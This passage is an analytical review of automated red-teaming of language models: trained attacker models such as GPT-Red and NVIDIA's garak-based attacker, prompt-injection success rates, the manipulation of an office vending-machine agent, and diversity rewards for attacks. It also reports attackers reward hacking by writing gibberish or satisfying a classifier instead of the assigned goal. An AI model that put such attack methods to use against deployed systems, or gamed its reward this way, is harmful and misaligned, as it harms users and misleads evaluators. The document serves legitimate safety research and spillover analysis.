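Capability researchers have built loops with nearly the same structure. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both writes coding tasks and solves them, without a human-written training set. The tasks are of three kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that could have produced a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe to run and gives the same result every time. Valid tasks go into a store, and the model sees a sample of them when it writes new ones. The check serves the same purpose as GPT-Red's validity test, and the store is much like a failure archive.

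*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to search agents. A proposer writes questions with checkable answers and a solver searches for the answers. The two start from the same model and train in alternation, with GRPO updating the solver. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, which pushes it towards harder ones, just as a more robust defender pushes GPT-Red towards stronger attacks. *J-Zero* (2026) has a challenger, a solver and a judge, which correspond closely to the attacker, target and judge in automated red-teaming. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where a program can't simply check the answer.

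The citations give little evidence that these systems grew out of red-teaming. If they had, they would be the clearest case of spillover in the field. *G-Zero* cites a method for self-play on collections of documents, another in which agents set themselves challenges, and *Absolute Zero*, all of which are capability work. *J-Zero* cites work on self-play for fine-tuning and tool use, as well as a 2018 proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei for supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to judge. That proposal came out of safety research but not red-teaming research, and the citation doesn't show how much *J-Zero* draws on it.

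On the safety side, Paulus and colleagues trace self-play to game-playing research from 2018 and to recent training on maths and logic. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that trained language models against each other over several rounds of attack and defence, two years before *Absolute Zero*, so it's unclear from the dates which field borrowed from the other. Both fields most likely drew on the same older work on games.

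The two uses also differ in a way that limits how directly methods can be copied between them. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing one set of weights makes sense when a teacher model sets maths problems for a student, because both benefit if the model gets better at maths. Attack and defence conflict, because a model that will write harmful attacks when asked is an unsafe defender. They therefore trained two separate models, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues. A single-model system like *Absolute Zero* does not need most of the machinery required to train two models.

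### What could flow back

The algorithm, the training code, the environments and the computing budget each give different results on the four tests.

The algorithm is entirely general-purpose, as the maths substitution showed, and GRPO was designed for maths. The counterfactual test is just as easy, since anyone can download the algorithm. On the measurement test, AdvGRPO's defenders scored about the same as the original model on general benchmarks, such as 73.4 against 73.5 on the knowledge test MMLU. The GDPO results are more informative about the algorithm itself, because changing a few lines raised maths scores. If a red-teaming team had discovered that formula first, publishing it would plainly have been spillover. The algorithm has been capability-neutral so far because safety teams have mostly taken it from others, and that could change with the next improvement.

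On the correlation test, AdvGRPO's gains in attack success came mostly from training rather than from a more capable base model, at least in this family of models. With a single message, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 on 15.8% of the AdvBench goals, and an untrained model twice the size did so on 23.3%. Training raised these figures to 72.5% and 79.1%.

The training code is harder to judge. At small scale, nothing about it is secret. VeRL is public, GDPO is available for three widely used libraries, and Meta has published the code for its attacker–defender game. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on four A100 chips, and Paulus and colleagues on sixteen H200s for at most two days, so a university group could reproduce either training run.

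GPT-Red, by contrast, has to run the defender many times while the attacker works on a single attack, run it once more for the final result, and eventually update both models. Doing this at the scale of a production run probably took new engineering, and Wallace et al. thank two colleagues for support with "self-play training infrastructure". With the hostile goal removed, the same software could train one agent to set tasks for another, or two agents to work together. OpenAI has not published any measurement of how well this would work. The laboratories most able to use such software may have their own version.

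If that code does help capability work, it would probably do so mostly inside OpenAI and as soon as it is built, so keeping it private would not prevent this. A safety team at a laboratory could at least record which changes to shared training software came from its project and whether colleagues use them for other runs.

The red-teamers converted OpenAI's existing capability tasks into these environments by adding a place for the attack, the attacker's goal and the checks. Most of these additions have no purpose without an attack, and OpenAI already had the underlying tasks, so for OpenAI itself the counterfactual gain from those tasks is close to nil. The environments look alarming on the substitution test because removing the attack leaves one of these existing capability tasks.

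Some of the added machinery might still be useful for capability training. Instead of a malicious email, the program could insert one that is out of date or contradicts another, and reward the agent for noticing and finishing the job correctly. An agent trained this way might become more reliable at ordinary office work, but this is an inference from how the environments are built, and Wallace and colleagues report no such experiment. With the attack removed, the tasks where a program checks whether the model has followed its developer's instructions, such as sorting text into a fixed format, would probably also serve as ordinary training in following instructions.

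If OpenAI released the converted environments whole, other developers would get its agent tasks along with the attacks, and the tasks could well be more valuable for capability training. This is also an inference, but it suggests that a team could release its goals, checks and conversion method without the underlying tasks.

The defender also earns reward for completing the original task, so measuring spillover from the environments would require a control copy trained on the same tasks without attacks. Otherwise, a defender that improves at summarising email during red-teaming may just have had more practice at it. Safety scores from these environments need a similar check for the correlation test, because a model that is better at the task may also be better at ignoring instructions in an email to do something else.

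Computing power is the most general-purpose of the four components, since the chips that trained GPT-Red could have trained a better coding model instead. It's also the only one that can't be reused after the run. If a laboratory's budget is fixed, a large safety run leaves less for capability work, so the run's direct effect on capabilities may be negative. The part of the run spent on ordinary post-training environments is an exception, but OpenAI could have done that training without any red-teaming.

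The spending did produce some knowledge that others can use. Wallace and colleagues report that self-play between frontier models remained stable in controlled experiments and that they then scaled the method to the size of a production run. A capability team unsure whether to invest in training two large models together now has a reason to try. It would have learned less from the small academic systems, and it can use the result without OpenAI's code, environments or attacker.

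The size of the budget also affects how to interpret GPT-Red's attack results. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from, but GPT-Red had received much more training, some of it on ordinary tasks. Part of its advantage may therefore come from that extra training rather than from practice at attacking.

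## The trained attacker model

A trained attacker's success depends on its base model, its harness and its attack training. The base model can already read, reason and write, and the harness is the software that lets it try a draft attack on the target, see the result and revise. A high attack success rate reflects all three, so it is poor evidence of what the attack training taught the model, or of whether any of that is general ability.

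### Separating the layers in small models

The cleanest comparison comes from small public models, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested each attacker against its own base model with the same instructions. The target was GPT-4.1. In one version the attacker sent a single message. In the other it held a conversation of up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next, which amounts to a simple harness. The table gives the share of HarmBench behaviours for which Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded a harmful reply:

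| Base model | One message, no attack training | One message, trained | Up to five messages, no attack training | Up to five messages, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.0% | 79.5% | 60.0% | 91.0% |

Without attack training, doubling the size of the model adds 4 points when the attacker has one message and 23 points in a conversation. Allowing a conversation adds 8 points for the smaller model and 27 for the larger. So a more capable base model gets more out of a harness that shows it the target's replies. Attack training adds between 31 and 47.5 points, more than either doubling the model's size or allowing a conversation. A trained 7-billion-parameter model with one message does better than an untrained model twice its size with five.

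Some of that gain could come from the attacker losing its reluctance to attack. This clearly happened with Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model that initially refused the task and went from 0.5% to 71%. To check the other models, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several that had already been modified not to refuse. An uncensored Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.5% with one message and 55% in conversation, slightly worse than the ordinary version. An uncensored GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored only 11.5% in conversation. For these models at least, removing refusals was not enough to produce a skilled attacker.

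The base model still matters a great deal when the attacker hasn't been trained to attack. In the correlation study discussed earlier, Panfilov and colleagues used 22 models with their refusals removed and no attack training. Attack success correlated with scores on almost every benchmark, but more closely with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with the science and engineering parts. They speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, though they point out that a correlation can't establish this and that multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasion. They also warn that the trend might not hold for a weak model with specialised training. The table above appears to show such a case.

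### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

The results for GPT-Red show the same three layers, though less cleanly. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the 2025 public prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target. It did considerably better with access to the target, and GPT-Red did best. In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%.

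The popular comparison of 84% with 13% therefore reflects much more than attack training. If GPT-5.5 alone was at about the human level, the other 71 points came from access to the target and from training, and both contributed substantially. GPT-Red also made more trial runs than GPT-5.5, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded more often at the same number of trial runs. Some of this remaining advantage may come from the ordinary tasks in its training.

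In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues isolated the effect of the harness by freezing the attacker's weights. They gave the attacker a fixed number of calls to the target on Guo and colleagues' instruction-conflict tasks, to use either on independent attempts or on revising one attack after seeing each result. Revising worked better for the same number of calls, and its advantage grew as that number increased.

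Much of what GPT-Red does inside the harness is ordinary technical work. In one example, it wrote a script that ran five versions of a draft five times each and counted the target's answers. A competent coding model could do the same for any experiment. Most of this ability came from GPT-5.5, so it counts as inflow.

The second comparison gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same harness. Both models attacked a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios, trying to extract private data. They could choose which scenario to try next and apply lessons from one to another. Each model made three independent runs. On the easier scenarios, the two made similar progress for the same amount of text generated. GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks for harder scenarios. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the results suggest that a team that mainly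 wants to find easy failures may need only a good base model and a harness, without training an attacker.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals on the live machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The test didn't include an untrained attacker for comparison, so it is better evidence of misuse risk than of what training added.

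These results don't mean that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. People may think of situations or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, and the competition scenarios came with the setting and goal already chosen. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that the model is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation and not yet very good at attacks through images. OpenAI's human testers still find attacks it misses, and they sometimes give it one of their own attacks and ask for variations.

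GPT-Red's weak spots suggest that training taught it a fairly narrow skill rather than a broad one. It had less training on attacks spread over several messages, on images and on jailbreaks, and two of its known weaknesses are in these areas. If training had mainly improved its general reasoning or persuasion, that should have helped in conversations too. This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody has published a test of GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on the same conversational attacks.

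Some of the attacker's skill is even narrower, since it is specific to the targets used in training. An early version trained against nine frozen targets learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses, so the attacks it found for one often failed on others. In attacker-only runs, where the targets did not train in response, attackers became good against the target they practised on but did worse against new ones.

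### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

The NVIDIA model by Padmakumar and colleagues (April 2026) was meant to accept a new goal in plain language and pursue it without further training. An attacker that learned only the quirks of its targets would be of little use to anyone else.

The goals came from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses and has a detector program for each type of failure. Padmakumar and colleagues trained on 15 goals. Most involve getting the target to write offensive text, such as insults, profanity or threats, and a couple involve things like software product keys. They held out another six goals, all related to code. Three involve getting the target to produce malware, raw terminal control codes, and code that exploits a template system used in web software. The other three involve Python, Ruby and Rust code that relies on packages that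 don't exist.

For each goal, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, wrote the message from one example and one disguise. Padmakumar and colleagues kept the attacker's safety training instead of starting from an uncensored model. They trained separate versions against three targets and tested them on two, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.

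The version that scored best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on new prompts for the training goals, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. On the held-out goals, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, although it did not score best in validation. Training therefore raised the success rate by about 51 percentage points on the training goals and by 8 to 17 points on the held-out goals.

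Those two gains are not quite comparable, because the scoring changed along with the goals. A large model scored the training goals by answering yes-or-no questions, much as in training. Garak's detectors scored the held-out goals, and the attacker had never trained on their output, which guards against rewarding an attacker that has only learned to exploit its training scorer. But the detectors are crude. The malware detector only checks for code, and it misses some programming languages. On some held-out goals, every model scored zero because the automatically rewritten goal no longer matched what the detector checks for. Padmakumar and colleagues did not have people check the results, and they say specialists would have been needed to judge how harmful the code was.

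The attacker also showed signs of overfitting. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. The attacker probably learned something reusable in the first pass and more about insults and profanity in later ones.

Training didn't automatically make the attacks more varied either. Padmakumar and colleagues represented the meaning of each successful attack as a list of numbers and measured how similar the attacks for each goal were. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than those of the trained versions. But among the trained versions, those that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks, so a higher success rate did not require relying on one kind of attack. Adding a reward for diversity helped in one configuration and made training collapse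 in another.

The held-out results show that the attacker learned something beyond its training goals. A model trained to elicit insults became better at getting other models to write unsafe code. The skill that transferred seems to be turning a goal and a suggested disguise into a message that works. The large Qwen3 model still supplied examples and disguises for the new goals, so Qwen3-8B did not have to invent its whole approach.

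The results do not show any improvement at ordinary tasks. All six held-out goals are attacks in which one model writes a message that makes another produce something it shouldn't. Padmakumar and colleagues did not test whether the trained model was better or worse than Qwen3-8B at mathematics, programming or following instructions.

The goals about missing packages come closest to ordinary coding work. Relying on a package that doesn't exist is a common coding error, so an attacker that can provoke it might help a coding team find where its model goes wrong. Each such prompt could become a training problem if it were paired with a correct solution. That would be a real route to spillover, but the NVIDIA pipeline has no step for producing solutions, since its judges only have to recognise the error.

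### Evidence of wider gains

No published study appears to have tested a dedicated attacker on general benchmarks before and after its attack training. Nor does anyone appear to have used an attacker trained for safety work to write training problems for ordinary tasks. Two pieces of research come close.

The first is Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. As *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes it, the attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, so that the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. Because the two roles share weights, tests of the defender are also tests of a trained attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues list its scores next to those of its base model, Qwen2.5-7B:

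| Benchmark | Base model | After training in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.5 | 71.9 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 51.5 | 48.1 |
| ARC-C (science reasoning) | 89.9 | 80.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.3 | 25.9 |

All four scores fell. Attack practice may not be the cause, because the same model was also learning to defend itself and to write hidden reasoning before each answer. Sharing weights between attacker and defender may have caused some of the drop, since the system from Paulus and colleagues keeps them in separate models and its defender scored 90.0 on ARC-C, though the training algorithms also differed. Still, if learning to attack gave a model a large general boost, it should have shown up in these scores, and it didn't.

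The ordinary tasks in GPT-Red's training hint at the same thing, because Wallace and colleagues evidently thought that attack practice alone might not maintain the model's general abilities. But they haven't published general benchmark scores for GPT-Red, so outsiders can't tell whether the precaution was necessary or effective.

The other near case, *Seirênes* (2026), goes in the opposite direction. It trains a model to reason well despite misleading context. One role writes plausible distractions, the other has to solve the problem anyway, and both share the same weights. The reward depends on verifiable reasoning. This is the nearest match to the maths substitution described earlier, because it uses an attacker to improve capabilities. But *Seirênes* built its attacker for that purpose and did not reuse a model trained to find safety failures. It does place its method in a tradition that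 includes red-teaming and other systems in which one model plays two roles. If anything moved from safety work to capability work here, it was the idea of a learned attacker, and withholding the weights of GPT-Red would not have prevented that.

### Weights, prompts and harness

A team that builds an attacker can keep or share its harness, its prompts and its weights separately, and they carry different risks.

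Apart from the attack itself, the harness is a general-purpose loop in which one model writes a text, tries it on another model and revises it. The same loop could improve the instructions that one agent gives another, or an explanation meant for a weaker model. It probably causes little spillover, because such loops are common in agent software, though a major gain in efficiency could change that. The misuse risk of a harness tends to grow with time, since every stronger public model used in it becomes a stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

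Prompts that describe attack strategies are mostly specific to safety, since they have little use when the goal is ordinary. The templates around them, which ask a large model for varied examples of a goal, resemble those that developers already use to produce synthetic training data, so their spillover into general capabilities is likely to be negligible. The misuse risk of the prompts depends on the strategy they describe. When Bullwinkel and colleagues had the uncensored GPT-4o follow Crescendo, an existing strategy for attacks over several messages, its success on HarmBench rose from 11.5% to 35.5% without any training. Anyone can copy such a prompt into another model within minutes.

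The weights are harder to judge because they contain both the base model and the attack training. The general capabilities of an attacker built on Qwen3-8B are already public, so releasing its weights would add only the attack skill. GPT-Red is derived from GPT-5.5, so publishing its weights could greatly advance other developers' general capabilities, even if the attack training contributed nothing to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers as small sets of extra weights on top of a frozen base model, so a team using that method could separate the attack training from the base model.

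Attack training can add little to general capabilities yet carry a high misuse risk, because it rewards a model for knowing how other models fail. That knowledge is directly useful against deployed systems but does little for someone who wants to solve equations. Someone who wants a better coding model would start from the base model, while someone who wants to break into an AI agent would prefer the attacker, which saves them the cost of training, doesn't refuse and may work on targets it wasn't trained on. The best attacker from Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three models that were not in its training. The danger is greatest for systems whose developers have not trained them against the attacker. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate fell below 4% against GPT-5.6, which had been trained on its attacks.

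OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private, and Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that training an equivalent would not be trivial. Its weights are therefore more valuable to an attacker than those of a small academic model, which others could reproduce in a day or two. Keeping the model private also means that only OpenAI can measure how much the attack training improved its general capabilities. The company could compare GPT-Red's scores on general benchmarks with those of a copy of GPT-5.5 that has had the same ordinary training but no practice at attacking. This test would take little compute compared with the training run.

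## Rewards for diverse and novel attacks

Diversity rewards are meant to prevent mode collapse, in which the attacker model keeps repeating similar attacks and developers don't learn about other weaknesses. Models trained on mathematics lose variety in a similar way, so a fix that a safety team develops for its attacker might also improve reasoning models.

### How training narrows an attacker

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender against each other in three separate runs. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, and its reward depended only on their success. The defender received a short update after every second attacker update. The paper measures variety using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It divides the average distance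 between attacks on the same behaviour by the average before training, so a value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety.

After 24 attacker updates, the ratio was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of test behaviours on which the attackers' first attempt worked rose from at most 4% before training to between 58% and 85% at the final check. Variety did not fall straight away, and in two of the runs it first rose well above its starting level. But one family of attacks grew from 14% of the successes in the first three iterations to 63% in the last three.

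Part of the decline may be due to length. Long attacks tend to have more similar embeddings than short ones, and in two runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. Comparing only attacks of similar length gave final ratios of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The decision to stop training also came after checkpoints that showed clear narrowing, so the reported uncertainty is probably too small.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause by running the same setup under three conditions:

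| Condition | Variety at iteration 12 | Variety at iteration 24 | First iteration below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender updated | 0.891 | 0.552 | 16 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 10 |
| Defender updated, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 19 |

Updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six iterations, but the attacker eventually narrowed almost as much. The size of the delay is uncertain because each condition had only one run. The first two runs differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, before any defender update could have had an effect. The three earlier runs also had updated defenders, and at iteration 12 they were at 0.70 to 0.76, well below the 0.891 in the table. Each defender update was only about 12 training steps, so a defender that learned more might delay the narrowing longer.

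Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to the reward. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match from the previous iteration had succeeded. Training on success favours attacks that already have such an advantage, so the next batch contains more of them. Late in the run with an updated defender, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. The attacker had mostly abandoned approaches that worked nearly as well, because it was not rewarded for keeping them.

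This explanation rests on correlations, since Tava did not change the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. But it agrees with capability research that Tava cites, in which reasoning models' outputs also became less varied as the models trained on correct answers.

### Paying for novelty

If the reward causes the problem, one remedy is to change the reward. In curiosity-driven red-teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, the attacker earns extra for messages unlike its earlier ones. The full method has several such terms, but in simplified form the reward is

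R(x) = r(x) + λ · (1 − s(x))

where x is the attacker's message, r(x) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, s(x) is its similarity to the attacks already in the archive, and λ sets how much novelty is worth.

Suppose the attacker writes three messages for the PIN task, and λ is 0.5. The table gives what each would earn under four versions of the reward:

| Message | Similarity to archive | Success only | Bonus added | Bonus added only after success | Success times novelty |
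|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, but nearly repeats an old attack | 0.9 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| Works, and is mostly new | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Fails, but is very unusual | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus added, the new success earns a third more than the near-copy, as intended. The unusual failure earns 0.45 despite getting nothing out of the target. This matters even though the new success earns 1.4, because GRPO compares each attempt only with others in its group. In a group of three failures with similarities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the advantages without a bonus are all zero and the attacker learns nothing. With the bonus, the failures earn 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, and their advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22. GRPO then reinforces an unusual message that doesn't work about as strongly as it would reinforce a real success.

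The fix is to give the novelty bonus only to attacks that succeed. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) withholds it from any attack where the target's compliance falls below a threshold. In a test on 30 HarmBench behaviours, removing this threshold raised the paper's diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut the success rate of single attacks from 66.7% to 41.3%. Even with the threshold in place, setting the bonus to about twice its normal weight reduced the share of behaviours on which at least one of five attacks worked from 93.3% to 73.3%.

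Deciding what should count as new is harder. Song and colleagues compared the embeddings of attack messages and found that similarity depended more on the goal than on the strategy. In one of their comparisons, messages with the same goal and different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while those with the same strategy and different goals averaged 0.35. A reward based on plain embedding similarity would therefore mostly encourage changes of goal. Their method removes the part of the embedding that identifies the goal and measures distance on the rest. It also has a judge model label the strategies in each message, and gives higher rewards for strategies that are rare among the other attempts in the group.

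On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the resulting attacker succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 98.8% of goals against the model it had trained against. The strongest earlier attacker in the comparison managed 97.1%, with about half the diversity score. Training had rewarded something close to that score, so a separate count is better evidence of diversity. Song and colleagues counted distinct strategies using a list of 397 fine-grained ones that had played no part in the training. On three frontier models, they found 1.6 to 2 times as many in the new attacker's successes as in an equal number of the earlier attacker's. The most successful strategies differed from one model to another, so an attacker that has settled on one model's weak spot could easily miss another's.

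### Learning from earlier attempts

Beutel and colleagues show the attacker its earlier attempts at each goal. After each message, they tell the attacker whether it worked and ask for a different one, for five rounds in training and ten in testing. From the second round on, part of the reward is 1 minus the new message's similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The similarity measure, like that of the later CoFiBreak, leaves out the part of the embedding that reflects the goal, so that it compares style and tactics.

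They multiply the parts of the reward together instead of adding them. As the last column of the table shows, a new success then earns eight times as much as a near-copy, and a complete failure earns nothing, however unusual it is. (The real rewards are graded and rescaled, so the contrast is less extreme.) They also penalise long messages, because the attacker had found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to look original.

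For jailbreaks, plain reinforcement learning had a success rate of 96% but a diversity score of only 0.02. The paper's reproduction of the curiosity bonus had a success rate of 69% and a diversity score of 0.08, with very large differences between runs, and its full method reached 79% and 0.14. An attacker with no attack training had the highest diversity score, 0.24, but succeeded only 1% of the time. Because an attacker can easily produce varied attacks that fail, a diversity score is of little use without a success rate.

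The scores can also overstate an attacker's performance. The curiosity baseline's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their better score. The success rates come from a general classifier of harmful text, but when Beutel and colleagues checked whether attacks achieved the specific goals they were given, their multi-round attackers had a success rate of 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy the general classifier rather than achieve the assigned goals. In the prompt-injection experiments, where the goal-specific judge was the only measure of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time.

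### Grids and proportional sampling

Another approach keeps different kinds of attack from competing, so that one very effective trick can't replace all the others. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method by Samvelyan and colleagues, keeps a grid with topics along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. A language model rewrites a stored attack to suit a particular cell, a judge compares the result only with the attack already in that cell, and the better one stays. The search doesn't require changing any model's weights, but someone has to choose the topics and styles in advance, and the search won't go beyond them.

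Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change the aim of training itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward, while a GFlowNet tries to produce every attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(y) = R(y) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes message y, R(y) is its reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible messages. If only three messages were possible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, Z would be 1.8 and the attacker should write them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Ordinary training would push the attacker towards writing only the first.

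Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible messages, so earlier GFlowNets for language models estimated Z as they trained, which made the training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing two messages at a time. Their training minimises

[log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

which is zero when the ratio of the two probabilities equals the ratio of the two rewards. In the example, the attacker should write the first message three times as often as the third, and Z cancels out. They prove that a model which achieves zero on every pair also samples in proportion to reward. They then ignore pairs whose rewards are so close that the difference may be noise.

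They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against a target of the same size, had each method produce 1,024 attacks, and grouped the successful ones by similarity to count the distinct kinds:

| Method | Attack success rate (share of attacks) | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
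| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The curiosity bonus did badly here, as it had for Beutel and colleagues. Both times, though, researchers ran it as a baseline for their own competing method, and such bonuses are sensitive to tuning. Stable-GFlowNet's lead was also smaller on models it had not trained against. On Gemma 3, for example, it found about 35 distinct attacks, compared with 31 for Rainbow Teaming.

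Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety helped with defence, a test that doesn't depend on how one counts distinct attacks. For each method, they trained a copy of the target to refuse the attacks that method had found. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the copy trained on the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, while the earlier method's attacks succeeded only 0.03% of the time against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's.

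### Many defenders

GPT-Red's attacks are varied partly because it trains against a pool of defender models that are also learning. An attack that works on only one defender earns little reward, and earns less as that defender learns to resist it. In principle, this pushes GPT-Red to keep finding new attacks without an explicit measure of how similar its attacks are.

A pool of frozen models is not enough to keep attacks varied, since GPT-Red's early version mostly learned the specific weaknesses of the nine models it trained against. Tava's results suggest that defenders that keep learning will slow this narrowing, but the experiment used a single small defender with little training. It can't show how long a large pool of strongly trained defenders would keep an attacker's methods varied, or whether GPT-Red would still have benefited from a novelty bonus.

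### The same arithmetic on a maths problem

The same formula can reward diverse solutions to a maths problem if the messages are solutions and r is 1 for a correct answer. With λ at 0.5, a correct solution that nearly repeats a stored one earns 1.05, a correct solution by a different route earns 1.4, and a novel but incorrect solution earns 0.45 unless the bonus is limited to correct solutions.

The bonus serves a different purpose in mathematics than in red-teaming. A red-teamer wants the full set of different attacks, whereas someone with a maths problem usually needs only one correct answer. Variety helps in mathematics because a model that always tries the same method will never solve a problem that needs another.

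In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried something close to an archive. They turned each solution into an embedding, sorted the embeddings into cells and planned to reward solutions in rarely visited cells. This didn't work because most solutions fell into the same few cells. An embedding of a long chain of reasoning apparently loses most of what distinguishes one method from another.

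They replaced the archive with the model's own surprise. If the solution has T tokens, the curiosity signal is

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token)

where π(token) is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote it. A solution made of unlikely tokens gets a high score. The total reward is

r + ω · min(|r| / κ, αB)

where ω and α are weights, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward. If a wrong answer earns 0, the limit is 0 as well and the bonus disappears, just as it would with a gate. If a wrong answer earns a negative reward, an unusual mistake costs slightly less than a confident one.

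Adding this bonus to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four maths benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. That is a modest gain on one small model, and it depended on how the bonus was scheduled. When Dai and colleagues kept the bonus constant throughout training, the average stayed at 48.2. They got their best results when the bonus started strong and later dropped away, so that the model could settle on what worked. Red-teamers are trying to stop their attackers from settling in this way, so the best schedule for maths may be a poor one for red-teaming.

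Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found that reinforcement learning narrowed a model's reasoning. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, then tested the model on hard mathematics. The trained model put forward tentative ideas 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often than it had before training. They then added a bonus for correct puzzle solutions to which a frozen, earlier copy of the model assigned a low probability. Freezing the copy keeps the standard of novelty fixed as the model trains.

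The bonus brought both habits back towards their earlier levels. Given 32 attempts at each of 100 olympiad problems, the model solved 36% at least once with the bonus, compared with 29% with ordinary reinforcement learning. A difference of seven problems could be partly chance, and the gain was smaller when the model had only one attempt. But the bonus apparently helped the model find solutions it would otherwise have missed, which is a gain in general capability.

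A reference model's probabilities can also be used to penalize unlikely text. Kwon and colleagues found that their classifier gave gibberish a moderate toxicity score, so the attacker could get reward by writing nonsense. To prevent this reward hacking, they set the reward to zero when the least likely tokens in a message are too improbable under a reference model. Without any such constraint, training found no successful attacks. Maniparambil and colleagues instead give extra reward for text to which a reference model assigns low probability. They can do this because a program has already confirmed that the solution is correct. A red-teaming classifier is easier to fool than such a program, so improbable text is more often a sign of reward hacking.

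### Who borrowed from whom

The citations in these two maths papers suggest that their bonuses came from research other than red-teaming, so the papers aren't good evidence of spillover. Dai and colleagues place their work in general reinforcement-learning research that includes counts of rarely visited states and two methods from 2017 and 2018 that reward an agent for reaching situations it can't predict. They don't cite Hong and colleagues' red-teaming paper, although both titles contain "curiosity-driven". Maniparambil and colleagues compare their bonus with other ways of preserving variety in reasoning models, and they don't mention red-teaming in their account of earlier work.

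The other methods also started outside safety. Rainbow Teaming uses quality-diversity search, which came from evolutionary computation. GFlowNets date from 2021, and researchers have used them to search for drugs, materials and biological sequences, and to train language models to reason. So far, red-teamers have mostly borrowed general methods and applied them to finding attacks.

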